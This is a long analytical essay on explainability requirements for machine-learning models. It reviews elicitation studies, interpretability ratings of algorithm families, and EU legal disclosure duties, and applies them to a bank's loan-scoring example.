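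They also varied the use of a taxonomy, which is a checklist of types of explanation need, such as how to operate the software, why it behaves as it does and what its specialist terms mean. Some participants saw the taxonomy at the start, and others saw it after talking or writing freely. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average number of distinct needs per participant, and the second is the number per person-hour.

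| Method | No taxonomy | Taxonomy from the start | Taxonomy after free discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 10.7 / 12.7 | 11.7 / 10.1 | 14.8 / 11.5 |
| Focus groups | 3.2 / 5.9 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 4.5 / 4.5 |
| Survey | 1.7 / 9.2 | not tested | 1.9 / 9.3 |

Interviews were the most efficient method, and focus groups the least. The survey found the most needs in total, 364 with the taxonomy, but more than a fifth of the responses repeated a need someone else had already given. Only 277 of the 895 people who started the survey finished it.

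The effect of the taxonomy is unclear. The "no taxonomy" figures were counted partway through interviews with the same people as the "after free discussion" figures, so the number of needs could only go up. Comparing the nine interviewees who saw the taxonomy at the start with the nine who saw it later is more informative. The second group named 27% more needs, but their interviews also averaged about 16 minutes instead of 12. Per person-hour, the gain was about 13%. The researchers ran no significance tests, and with nine people in each group, a few talkative interviewees could account for the difference.

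A larger concern is that the study counts needs without establishing which ones are real. Showing people a checklist of possible explanations is close to offering them those explanations, so some of the extra needs may come from the why-not mentality. Still, the interviews and the survey had only 25 needs in common when both used the taxonomy after free discussion, so a team that relies on one method will probably miss many needs.

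The participants were also describing software they already used at work, which was not a machine-learning system. Loan officers asked about a credit model that does not yet exist would have much less experience to draw on.

### A workshop at Daimler Truck

Habiba and colleagues studied how engineers handle explainability throughout the requirements process. Their eight participants at Daimler Truck worked on Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance function that vehicle-safety regulations require. The participants thought aloud while eliciting, specifying and validating requirements, and used three techniques at each stage. The results, published in 2026, are preliminary.

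Elicitation broke down because the participants did not agree on what an explanation was. Those who interviewed each other got vague or conflicting answers. Those who analysed tasks step by step could not work out where in the workflow an explanation belonged. The brainstorming group drifted towards familiar system properties. The engineers gave explainability lower priority than performance and safety, which they found more concrete and easier to measure.

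At the specification stage, the participants wrote requirements in structured sentences. These overlapped with requirements for transparency, fairness and accountability, and nobody was sure how to test them. Use-case diagrams, which show what each user does with a system, had no obvious way to show a quality that affects every function. Graphs of how qualities support or obstruct one another showed the trade-offs, but participants found them complex and hard to manage.

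At the validation stage, reviewers could not decide whether a system would meet the requirements because these had no measurable acceptance criteria. Participants who checked compliance with regulations struggled with the legal terms, and no legal expert was present. Habiba and colleagues conclude that the difficulties accumulate, with the lack of an agreed meaning at the start leading to untestable requirements and then to an inconclusive review.

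That seems plausible, but only two or three people used each technique, so the study cannot show which technique works best. The participants were engineers and researchers, and no truck driver took part. Four of the researchers had also conducted the interviews with 14 practitioners, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than if separate teams had run them.

The most useful finding for the bank is that explainability can lose priority. Vogelsang and Borg's interviewee reported that customers in finance gave up predictive power for explanations, but at Daimler Truck, explainability lost priority before anyone had decided that it should. A team can guard against this by giving each explainability requirement its own measure and rank before discussing trade-offs.

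### Nine infants in Trondheim

The most detailed evidence comes from *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), which followed a team at a Norwegian hospital for 18 months as it turned an image-recognition model into a tool for clinicians. The model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video, and was developed from 557 videos collected over 17 years. No biomarker for the condition is known, and specially trained clinicians usually reach a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old. One of them described the judgement as a "gut feeling" that comes from observing the child.

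The developers expected clinicians to reject the tool unless it explained itself, so they began by asking the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say. Mock-ups did not help, and the clinicians, busy with real patients, saw the exercise as an interruption. Laboratory experiments with several candidate explanations would have cost too much. The team therefore decided to use the tool in the clinic without explanations and wait for questions.

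The head of the clinic allowed this provided that clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on the infant's further treatment. Three clinicians took part, and the team met them after each infant to decide what to build next.

The model estimated the first infant's risk at 1%, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. It gave the same estimate for the second infant, but the clinicians disagreed because they had noticed some slightly worrying signs. This disagreement prompted the first request for an explanation. Hanne, a specialist in the condition, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

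The developers still did not know what to show her, so they spent three days watching the clinicians work. One clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video, and two colleagues did not. She replayed a ten-second stretch three times, pointing and making noises but hardly describing what she saw, until the others agreed. The developers guessed that clinicians might treat the model the same way if it pointed them to a stretch of video.

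By the third infant they had built a graph of the predicted risk for every five-second window. The overall prediction was 8%, and Hanne wondered why it was not lower. The risk rose in the last 30 seconds, so she and a colleague watched that part again and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs. The graph let her compare what she saw with the model's output. The clinicians used it in much the same way for five of the remaining six infants.

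The model predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy for the eighth infant, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

The team included two specialists in explanation methods and had expected to need tools such as SHAP. One of the specialists was surprised that the clinicians did not demand detailed explanations. The developers later realised they had assumed that clinicians, like them, would want to know which patterns the model relied on. The developers had wanted to know this because they felt responsible for the model's predictions.

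Sporsem and colleagues say the clinicians had an *evaluative requirement*, meaning that the system must present evidence in a way that lets users test its output against their own judgement. They argue that such requirements emerge through iteration, because experts often cannot explain their reasoning and start asking useful questions only when they have a working system in front of them. This conflicts with Obaidi and colleagues' finding that interviews are the most efficient method, but their comparison did not include observation. The two groups of users also differed greatly in how well they knew the software.

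The case is good evidence that asking first can fail, but weaker evidence that the graph was the right answer. The graph shows when the predicted risk was high but not why, and the clenched fist was the clinicians' own interpretation. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may project their reasoning onto the model and come to trust it too much. Hanne's reaction to the eighth infant could be an example, since she doubted herself before she doubted the prediction. The study tracked whether clinicians trusted the tool, and only a controlled experiment could show whether the graph improved their decisions.

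The study included only three clinicians, and two of the paper's authors were also informants, although they did not collect or analyse the data. The hospital, the university and one author may benefit financially if the tool is commercialised.

### Questions that shaped a rule-based model

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI*, used interviews to decide what a model should look like, whereas the Norwegian team had its model before it knew what to explain. The researchers, most of them at the University of Augsburg, wrote a template of seven questions and tried it at REHAU, whose products include plastic edge bands for furniture. The planned system would recommend machine settings to production-line operators.

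The researchers had in mind a learning classifier system, a set of if-then rules found by evolutionary search. Each rule has a condition that determines when it applies and a small model that makes the prediction. After a pilot interview with the director responsible for factory automation, they interviewed four employees for about 45 minutes each.

| Question, in brief | Main answers |
|---|---|
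| How much explanation do people want? | Operators want two or three sentences, on request. Process engineers want to analyse the model in depth. |
| How do people in the same role differ? | By experience, attitude and motivation, most of all among operators. |
| How many rules may the model have? | For operators, any number, as long as only about four apply at once. For process engineers, 15 to 20. |
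| How complex may a condition be? | For process engineers, no more than a range for each input. Data scientists would accept more. |
| Must the system explain why a rule's boundary lies where it does? | No. |
| How complex may a rule's prediction be? | Preferably a linear formula, with only three or four large weights. |
| What do people want to know about training? | Process engineers and data scientists want everything available. Operators care more about whose data and whose work went into the model. |

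These answers translate into design decisions. The developers can restrict conditions to ranges, use linear formulas, penalise large weights, cap the number of rules and let only the best three or so contribute to a prediction. These decisions constrain the fitted model but leave the developers free to choose the training algorithm. A requirement to use rules would be less precise, because it would allow a model with 200 rules as well as one with 15, and the process engineers could not use the larger one.

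The answers give much less support for the initial choice of a rule-based model. Heider and colleagues favoured one from the outset, and four of their seven questions are specific to such models. When asked about trade-offs, the data scientists were willing to replace a transparent model with an opaque one if the transparent model was substantially worse and the opaque one passed rigorous statistical analysis, so those answers would not have ruled out a neural network.

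The study also shows the risk of speaking for other people. In the pilot, the director thought that only data scientists might want to examine the whole model, but process engineers wanted to as well. Yet none of the four main interviewees was working as an operator. Two had started out as operators and answered partly from memory, and the operators' column of requirements depends heavily on their answers. The researchers had not yet built the system, so they could not check whether four rules and three sentences would satisfy real operators.

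### Before or after choosing a model

If requirements emerge only in use, a team cannot list them all before it chooses an algorithm, but if it leaves them until later, it may end up with a model that cannot meet them. Habiba and colleagues found that the practitioners they interviewed had trouble with requests for explanations that arrived after deployment, and took this as a reason to look for ways to specify such requirements earlier.

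The Norwegian case is inconclusive because the team was lucky. The explanation that clinicians used required only the model's output for short stretches of video. If Hanne had needed to know which joint movements raised the risk, the developers might have had to change the model, and they would have learned this only after 18 months. But requiring an interpretable model from the start would probably have ruled out the network they had, in order to provide an explanation that the clinicians turned out not to need.

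For the bank, the answer can differ between requirements. The law requires it to give refused applicants its reasons, so E1 has to be in place before the bank chooses a model, and so does the auditors' report in E3. E2, which covers what loan officers see, is a better candidate for discovery. The bank could train a logistic regression and a boosted ensemble on past applications, which takes less work than collecting 557 medical videos, and show officers the scores after they have made their own decisions. If the officers ask only for things both models can supply, E2 gives no reason to exclude either.

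The bank would still need to decide when to stop. Sporsem and colleagues describe a team that considered the problem solved once clinicians trusted the output, but officers might come to trust a misleading chart. After a few rounds of observation, the bank should therefore turn what it has learned into a requirement with an acceptance criterion, and test it with officers who did not take part. Some of them should be new to the job, since they have less judgement of their own to compare with the score.

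Comparing also takes time. The clinicians rewatched parts of the videos, and Sporsem and colleagues warn that such checking may disappoint managers who expect AI to speed up work. If the bank wants the model mainly to help officers process more applications per day, it needs to rank that goal against E2 before the trial begins.

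## Tables and procedures that match requirements to algorithm families

Once the bank has written E1, E2 and E3, it has to choose which kinds of model to train. Training and testing every kind would take a lot of work, since E1 alone requires fifty readers per model. The bank can reduce that work by looking up how explainable each algorithm family is supposed to be and dropping those with poor ratings before training anything.

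### Nine questions about an ADHD model

Barrera, Reina-Reina and colleagues (2022), in *Use of a i\*extension for Machine Learning*, describe a project that chose its algorithms this way. The aim was to help diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). There is no standard objective test for it, so whether a patient gets the diagnosis can depend on the doctor. The team wanted a model that classifies patients from an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Nine questions produced the requirements:

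1. *What problem must the model solve?* Deciding whether a patient has an attention disorder, and whether a patient has a hyperactivity disorder.
2. *How soon must the answer come?* As soon as possible, but there is no deadline.
3. *Which data matter?* Only the EEG signals. The team left age and social background for later projects.
4. *How detailed are the data?* The device takes 128 samples a second.
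5. *Which measures and scores would count as success?* Accuracy, precision, recall and the F1-score, with no minimum for any of them.
6. *Must the model be explainable?* Yes, this is "absolutely paramount".
7. *Is the distribution of the data likely to change?* No.
8. *Are the data biased?* Strongly, but the team's only response was to use other measures alongside accuracy.
9. *Does the model need any other quality?* Scalability is desirable but secondary.

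The team drew the answers as a diagram in iStar, a notation for an organisation's goals and the ways it could achieve them. Labels in the diagram show how each option affects each quality. "Makes" means the option is enough to achieve the quality, "helps" means it contributes to it, and "hurts" means it works against it. The team took its explainability labels from two published reviews, one on algorithms for diagnosing disease and one on interpretability in healthcare.

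Because explainability was mandatory, Barrera and colleagues kept only the algorithms that "make" or "help" it: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, bagging and random forest. (Bagging trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their outputs, as a random forest does with trees.) They considered it futile to train the others, which were support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, and AdaBoost and XGBoost, which produce boosted ensembles. They excluded no algorithms over scalability, a secondary requirement, and kept nearest neighbours even though it "hurts" scalability.

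The procedure is quick, and anyone can trace why it excluded XGBoost. But question 6 takes only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't establish whether the explanation is for a neurologist or a parent, or what it should cover. The filter is also oddly lenient for a mandatory requirement, since "help" means only that an algorithm family contributes something to explainability.

Barrera and colleagues report no results from trained models, so it is unknown how much the filter reduced accuracy. The answer to question 5 set no minimum score, so all four models could have performed poorly without violating a requirement. The engineers eventually decided to develop a new algorithm because they found too few explainable ones for cases like theirs, which suggests that the four shortlisted families had not solved the problem.

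### What happens to a family with a poor rating

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute. The table in the ICO's *Annexe 2* describes fifteen types of algorithm and comments on the interpretability of each. It rates linear regression and small decision trees high, support vector machines low, and neural networks and random forests very low. The guidance advises organisations to supplement support vector machines and neural networks with separate explanation tools where appropriate, and to consider ensembles case by case, but the table does not tell them to avoid the low-rated types.

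*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, requires developers to document which models they considered and how interpretable these were. If they don't use an interpretable model, they must explain why. The catalogue's list of interpretable models, dated July 2021, contains linear and logistic regression and their extensions, decision trees, rule learning, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. (Naive Bayes calculates the probability of each class as though the features were independent.) The bank could therefore use a boosted ensemble if it documented its reasons, and the measure doesn't specify how good those reasons have to be.

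Even for a model on the list, Poretschkin and colleagues require tests of whether explanations are clear to users and affected people, for example with testers whose qualifications match the intended audience. This is sensible, because following the catalogue's instructions for linear models could produce unhelpful explanations. Developers must specify the attributes that mattered most for a decision, which the catalogue identifies as those with the largest coefficients on normalised inputs. These coefficients are the same for everyone, so a bank that followed the instruction literally would send every refused applicant the same three reasons. To meet E1, the bank must also consider each applicant's own input values.

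*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the software requirements in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, and proposes additions for machine learning. One addition would require developers to choose the type of model that "maximizes interpretability relative to the expressiveness required" for the function. Expressiveness is the range of relationships between inputs and outputs that a model can represent. Developers would have to justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case, the documented argument that they have dealt with the hazards rigorously enough.

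Under Salay and Czarnecki's rule, developers first work out which algorithm families can do the job and then pick the most interpretable of those. The rule therefore allows a neural network if no other family can recognise pedestrians well enough. Somebody has to decide how much expressiveness the job needs, but the rule includes no measure of it. The ADHD team, by contrast, removed families for lack of explainability before anyone looked at accuracy.

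Here, engineers need interpretability to check the model. Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of the standard's methods could still be applied to a model nobody can interpret, counting highly recommended methods double. Even with a full software specification, only 26% of the verification methods remained, compared with 97% of the testing methods. Engineers can run test cases through a model without understanding it, but they need to understand it to inspect its logic or walk through it step by step.

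Tavares, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Variability-Aware Machine Learning Model Selection*, use feature models, which are diagrams of a product's options with rules for combining them. In their example, a car can have an electric window opener only if the car is electric. The same kind of rule can link a project's properties to an algorithm. They mention explainability as a consideration, noting that decision trees have been recommended for credit risk and logistic regression for medicine. But explainability has no role in their worked example, which predicts which of 299 heart-failure patients will die.

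The rules in that example come from a flowchart for the Scikit-learn software library and depend on factors such as the number of samples and whether the data are text. They lead to LinearSVC, a linear support vector machine. If it is "not working", which the researchers defined as an F1-score below 0.77, the next candidate is nearest neighbours. LinearSVC scored 0.78 on a test set of 60 patients. The reported figures imply that it identified 16 of the 19 patients who died and wrongly predicted death for six others. If it had missed one more death, its score would have been 30/40 = 0.75, and the next step would have been to try nearest neighbours.

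### Three senses of transparency

Most of these procedures treat interpretability as a single property. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses of what he calls transparency:

- *Simulatability* concerns whether a person can work through the whole model by hand.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
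- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, it is possible to prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks offer no such guarantee.

Lipton suggests separating two measures of simulatability, the total size of a model and the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with a million leaves may take only 20 steps to classify one loan applicant. A loan officer could follow those steps, but auditors could never read the whole tree.

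Linear models are not automatically the most interpretable across all three senses. Lipton grants that they have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but a linear model with thousands of weights is not simulatable, and a compact neural network might be easier to work through. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can use raw or lightly processed data. That engineering can make a linear model less decomposable. If the bank's regression used the logarithm of last quarter's card spending divided by its two-year average, the weight on that number would mean little to an applicant.

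Weights can mislead even when the inputs are easy to understand. In Lipton's example, vaccination may be positively or negatively associated with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. With either set of inputs, a reader who looks only at the vaccination weight could draw the wrong conclusion.

This is a good argument against assuming that linear models are interpretable, but a weaker one for neural networks. Decomposability requires an explanation for every input, parameter and calculation, and the internal weights of a deep network rarely have one. The argument is also weaker when simple inputs work well. Lipton himself reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains logistic regressions on banded values of inputs such as debt ratio and number of late payments, and that it cites interpretability as a reason.

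*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a much larger survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, includes a table that classifies model families by the three senses of transparency. Linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, rule learners, generalized additive models and Bayesian models can all be transparent, but in which sense depends on the particular model. A decision tree is simulatable if a person can manage its size and understand its features. A larger tree is only decomposable, and an even larger one with complex relations between features is only algorithmically transparent. The table marks tree ensembles, support vector machines and multi-layer neural networks as transparent in none of the three senses and as needing post-hoc explanation.

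In the table by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, a transparent family can stop counting as transparent as its models grow, but an opaque family stays opaque however small its models are. The table also lists post-hoc explanation as "not needed" for every transparent family. In the accompanying text, however, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that linear and logistic regression may need it, mainly as visualisations, when the audience is not expert. Refused loan applicants are such an audience, so a bank that used only the table would miss an exception that applies to it.

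The third sense has also changed. For Lipton it concerns training, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from an input to an output. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes qualify because this process can be fully inspected. By that test a neural network should qualify too, since anyone who has its weights can check every multiplication.

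### Families that change sides

Several other papers sort families in passing. They include a review of explanation methods for software engineering, *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023); a general survey, *Explainable AI* (2021); and a paper on training decision trees to be fair, *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022). Together with the tables above, they put the same families on both sides of the line:

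| Family | Favourable ratings | Unfavourable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Barrera and colleagues: "makes" or "helps" explainability. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*: inherently interpretable. | ICO: very low. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: not transparent in any sense. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees*: interpretable neither globally nor locally. |
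| Support vector machine | *Explainable AI*: transparent. | Barrera and colleagues: excluded. ICO: low. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: not transparent in any sense. |
| Decision tree | ICO: high, if small. Poretschkin and colleagues: interpretable. | Low in an earlier comparison, a result that *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls counter-intuitive. |

If the ADHD team had used the ICO's table instead of its two reviews, it would probably have dropped random forest. The ICO's reasons are that a forest can contain thousands of trees and that each tree can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A doctor could read one tree, but the prediction combines the results of all of them. The reviews' favourable ratings may reflect something else, such as the list of most important features that random forest software often provides. Such a list would be useful to some people, but it doesn't let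 them understand the model from its form.

The line between random forests and boosted trees is also hard to defend. Suppose AdaBoost uses trees that ask only one question each. Every tree *hₜ* then depends on a single feature, and the model's score is a weighted sum of the trees, so developers can collect the trees that use the same feature:

*F(x) = Σₜ αₜhₜ(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)*

Here *αₜ* is the weight of tree *t*, and each *fⱼ* is a step-shaped curve that the bank could plot. This is a generalized additive model, which the ICO rates as having good interpretability. The ADHD team would have excluded it because of its name. Explainable boosting machines, an interpretable method covered in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, also use boosting to build additive models.

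The disagreement about support vector machines has a similar cause. A linear one gives each feature a single weight and adds up the weighted features, as logistic regression does before applying the logistic function. Nonlinear versions compare a new case with stored examples and add up weighted similarities, which is much harder to follow. The model that Tavares and colleagues trained on 13 clinical features was linear, but a filter like the ADHD team's would have removed it and kept a logistic regression that also had 13 weights.

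Some neural networks are interpretable. For example, a network with a single unit can be identical to a logistic regression. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes the division of models into transparent and opaque families as a convention, which holds partly because current applications rarely use single-unit networks.

### Conditions that belong to the fitted model

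The ICO attaches conditions to many of its favourable ratings. Linear regression becomes less interpretable as the number of features grows, decision trees must stay "manageably small", and rule lists become less clear as they get longer. Nearest-neighbour explanations are more convincing when there are few features. These conditions all concern the fitted model, which does not exist yet when a team is choosing an algorithm family.

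One solution is to turn the condition into a limit on training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts ordinary decision trees as simulatable but caps their depth at six questions, which means at most 2⁶ = 64 leaves. The bank can check a limit like that, but it still has to find out whether its own loan officers can use a tree with 64 leaves.

The ADHD team's labels carried no such limits, and they would be harder to justify for EEG data. The recordings have 19 channels, each sampled 128 times a second, which gives 2,432 numbers per second. A logistic regression with one weight for each number in a ten-second recording would have 24,320 weights. The engineers would more likely condense the signals into a smaller set of features first, but then a doctor could understand the model only if she understood those features. Questions 3 and 4 recorded the type and resolution of the data,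 but the answers did not affect the explainability labels.

A limit on size can also reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the data. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, use the example of a boundary along the line *y = x*. Suppose applicants have income and debt scores from 0 to 1, and the right policy is to approve those whose income score is higher. A linear model needs only two weights for this, +1 and −1.

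Each split in a standard decision tree tests only one score, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If it divides income into *m* equal bands and puts one debt threshold in the middle of each, it has 2*m* leaves and misclassifies 1/(4*m*) of applicants, assuming they are evenly spread. Getting the error down to 1% takes 25 bands and 50 leaves, and getting it down to 0.1% takes 500 leaves.

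Sheh and Monteath consider such a large set of rules as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network. That seems a little strong, because an applicant could still look up her band and see which threshold she missed. But the tree does obscure a simple relationship. If the bank added a feature for income minus debt, the tree would need only one question, so the choice of features can matter more than the choice between trees and linear models.

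### Source, depth and scope

Even a rating with good conditions on size can merge different needs. Sheh and Monteath propose three dimensions for matching the explanations that an application needs with those that an algorithm can provide. Their paper dates from 2018, so its account of what neural networks can explain is out of date. The dimensions themselves do not depend on that account:

- *Source* is where the explanatory information comes from. An *introspective* explanation comes from the process that produced the decision. A *post-hoc rationalisation* comes from another system, or from observing the decision-making process from the outside. Intermediate cases exist.
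- *Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An *attribute* explanation covers how the model used its inputs, and may identify only which inputs mattered or also describe how the model used them. A *model* explanation adds how the training data and background knowledge led to the model.
- *Scope* is what the explanation is about. A *justification* concerns a particular decision or group of decisions. *Teaching* covers anything broader, including how far an input would have to move to change the result.

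(In a passage on forensic and compliance uses, the paper swaps two labels, calling "model" a scope and "justification" and "teaching" depths.)

The bank's three requirements differ on all of these dimensions:

| Requirement | Source | Depth | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: refused applicants | Introspective, or at least with high fidelity, because the law requires the factors the bank actually considered | Which attributes mattered | Justification |
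| E2: loan officers | Either, if it helps officers find errors | How the model used each attribute | Justification |
| E3: auditors | Introspective, or at least with high fidelity | How the model used postcode, and perhaps which training data led to this | Teaching |

A single interpretability rating for nearest neighbours does not show which kinds of explanation it can provide. Poretschkin and colleagues list it as interpretable, and the ADHD team kept it for its explainability. The bank could tell a refused applicant that seven of the ten most similar past borrowers failed to repay. This explanation comes directly from the decision process and identifies the training records responsible. But it does not name the three factors that lowered her score, so the model fails E1 unless the bank adds a further analysis. The model also has no postcode weight for the auditors to look up.

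A small logistic regression would provide the three factors and the postcode effect, but its weights don't show which past borrowers' data produced them. If a table gives both algorithm families the same rating, the bank can't use it to choose between them.

Sheh and Monteath also use their dimensions to explain why researchers disagree about whether neural networks are explainable. Researchers who only expect to learn which inputs mattered for one decision can reasonably call a network explainable, while those who expect an account of how the network used those inputs may disagree. By contrast, they think decision trees can supply every kind of explanation in the scheme, if developers retain or reconstruct information about the training process and the tree suits the problem.

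By design, the scheme excludes aspects that other researchers have covered, such as how to present an explanation to a particular audience. The bank would therefore need to add source and depth to Kohl's template, which already specifies the audience and context.

### Filtering and trading

A requirement's priority level determines how a team uses the ratings for it. If the requirement is mandatory, the team removes every candidate that fails it, however accurate. If the requirement is weighted, a good rating on one quality can make up for a bad rating on another.

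Suppose the bank codes explainability as low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3, then scores each model by adding its accuracy in percentage points to twice its explainability rating.

| Model | Accuracy | Explainability | Score with high = 3 | Score with high = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | High | 81 + 2 × 3 = 87 | 81 + 2 × 5 = 91 |
| B | 86 | Low | 86 + 2 × 1 = 88 | 86 + 2 × 1 = 88 |

Model B wins by one point. If the bank codes "high" as 5 instead of 3, model A wins by three points, although both models keep the same ratings. The result changes because the words "low", "medium" and "high" only give an order, but the formula uses the distances between their codes. Model A is five points behind on accuracy, and moving from low to high is worth four points of accuracy with the original coding and eight with the new one.

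*A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) scores the interpretability of trees and rules as a weighted combination of predictive performance, stability and simplicity, but the researchers acknowledge that choosing the weights is an unresolved issue. If the bank added accuracy to such a score, it would count predictive performance twice.

A filter's result does not depend on how the ratings are coded as numbers. If only a high rating passes, the bank chooses model A whether it codes "high" as 3 or 5. The result depends instead on the cut-off. The ADHD team accepted "help", and its shortlist might have been shorter if it had required "make". A filter also gives the same answer if model B is 99% accurate. That may be right for a legal duty but would be strange for a mere preference.

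Salay and Czarnecki apply requirements in a strict order instead. They want developers to choose a model type that builds in known facts about the task, such as that a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in another part of the image, but only where this doesn't conflict with the interpretability requirement. Developers don't have to decide how much interpretability to trade for built-in knowledge, because interpretability always takes priority.

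For a preference like E2, the bank could decide, before seeing any results, how much accuracy it would give up. It might accept a loss of at most three points for a model that passes the loan officers' test. It would then choose model B, which fails the test, over model A, which passes but is five points less accurate. E1 and E3 are mandatory and work as filters, but the bank can apply them to the results of its own tests. It could start with a logistic regression, which is rated favourably in every table here, and train a boosted ensemble alongside it. If both pass E1 and E3, a poor rating for boosted trees in a table is no reason to reject the ensemble.

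## What laws, supervisors and standards ask of a model

The bank can ignore a rating table, but it must meet E1 because the law requires lenders to give reasons. If a statute or a supervisor also required a particular kind of model, the bank could stop comparing candidates and train that kind.

Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, looked for the connection between European legal texts and types of model. They sorted the duties of private organisations into four levels, according to what an organisation has to disclose:

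- *The main features used.* Consumer law obliges online marketplaces to give the "main parameters" behind a ranking and their relative importance. A regulation from 2019 obliges platforms to give business customers much the same information.
- *All the features used.* Belgian insurance law obliges insurers to give their "segmentation criteria". Guidelines on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, mention "the criteria relied on in reaching the decision".
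- *How the features are combined.* The GDPR guidelines also mention "the rationale behind" a decision.
- *The whole model.* Under a directive on financial markets, a supervisor can ask an investment firm for information about its algorithmic trading and the systems it uses.

The law does not separate these levels as neatly. The GDPR guidelines join the rationale and the criteria with "or", so a lender could read them as permission to list only its criteria.

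### Which models can supply each level

The table applies the reasoning of Bibal and colleagues to four algorithm families.

| To be disclosed | Linear model | Decision tree | Ensemble of trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main features | Read from the weights | Read from the questions | Importance scores | Importance scores |
| All features | Those with a non-zero weight | Those that appear in a question | Often nearly all inputs | Usually all inputs |
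| Combination behind one decision | The weighted sum | The path to the leaf | An approximation, such as LIME | An approximation, such as LIME |
| Whole model | The list of weights | The flowchart | Impossible, on their account | Impossible, on their account |

Every model family can supply a list of its main features. In a random forest, each tree's random sample usually leaves out about 37% of the records. The software can test the tree on those records, shuffle the values of one feature among them and measure how much the error rises. A large rise means that the tree depends on that feature. Shuffling also works for a neural network, with any set of test data. The resulting scores are global, so they suit a marketplace that has to describe its ranking in general, but a refusal letter needs a local measure, which explains a single decision.

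A complete list of features is also within reach of every family, since developers know what they feed into a model. Bibal and colleagues see the difficulty in the number of features and suggest a sparsity penalty such as Lasso. Training then minimises

*error + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)*

where the *w*'s are the weights and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A larger *λ* pushes more weights to exactly zero, and those features drop off the list. Decision trees shorten the list differently. A decision that takes six questions involves at most six features, even if the whole tree uses forty.

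Model families differ more in how clearly they show the way features combine. A small linear model or tree shows this directly, whereas LIME approximates an opaque model near one decision, giving what Bibal and colleagues call "insights" into how it behaves there. The guidelines do not specify how closely such an approximation must match the model to count as the rationale.

Bibal and colleagues exclude models only at the whole-model level, where they conclude that organisations can use only interpretable ones. They argue that nobody can provide a black-box model if it is non-parametric, or understand it if it is a neural network. Neither argument is convincing. A nearest-neighbour model is non-parametric, but a firm could provide it by handing over the stored records and the measure of similarity. Statisticians usually class decision trees as non-parametric too. A firm using a neural network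 could also supply everything the directive lets a supervisor request: a description of its trading strategies, details of its parameters or limits, its main controls and further information. The exclusion depends on reading "information about" a system as requiring a model that the supervisor can understand from its form.

Public authorities have heavier duties. They must state all the factual and legal grounds for an administrative decision, and a judge must also answer the parties' arguments. A linear model has no advantage over a neural network here, because its weights contain no legal grounds. Bibal and colleagues considered these duties an open challenge for machine learning. Language models can now draft legal reasoning, but an authority would still have to show that it based its decision on the drafted grounds.

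### Why a formula is not enough

The EU's Court of Justice has since clarified what the GDPR requires. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

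According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. According to the judgment, as quoted in heise's *ECJ*, the GDPR does not necessarily require the company to disclose the whole algorithm.

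In terms of the four levels, the Court requires disclosure of the features and how they were used, and does not accept the whole model as a substitute. The levels are therefore not cumulative, and a refused applicant who receives only a page of regression weights still has a legal claim to an explanation.

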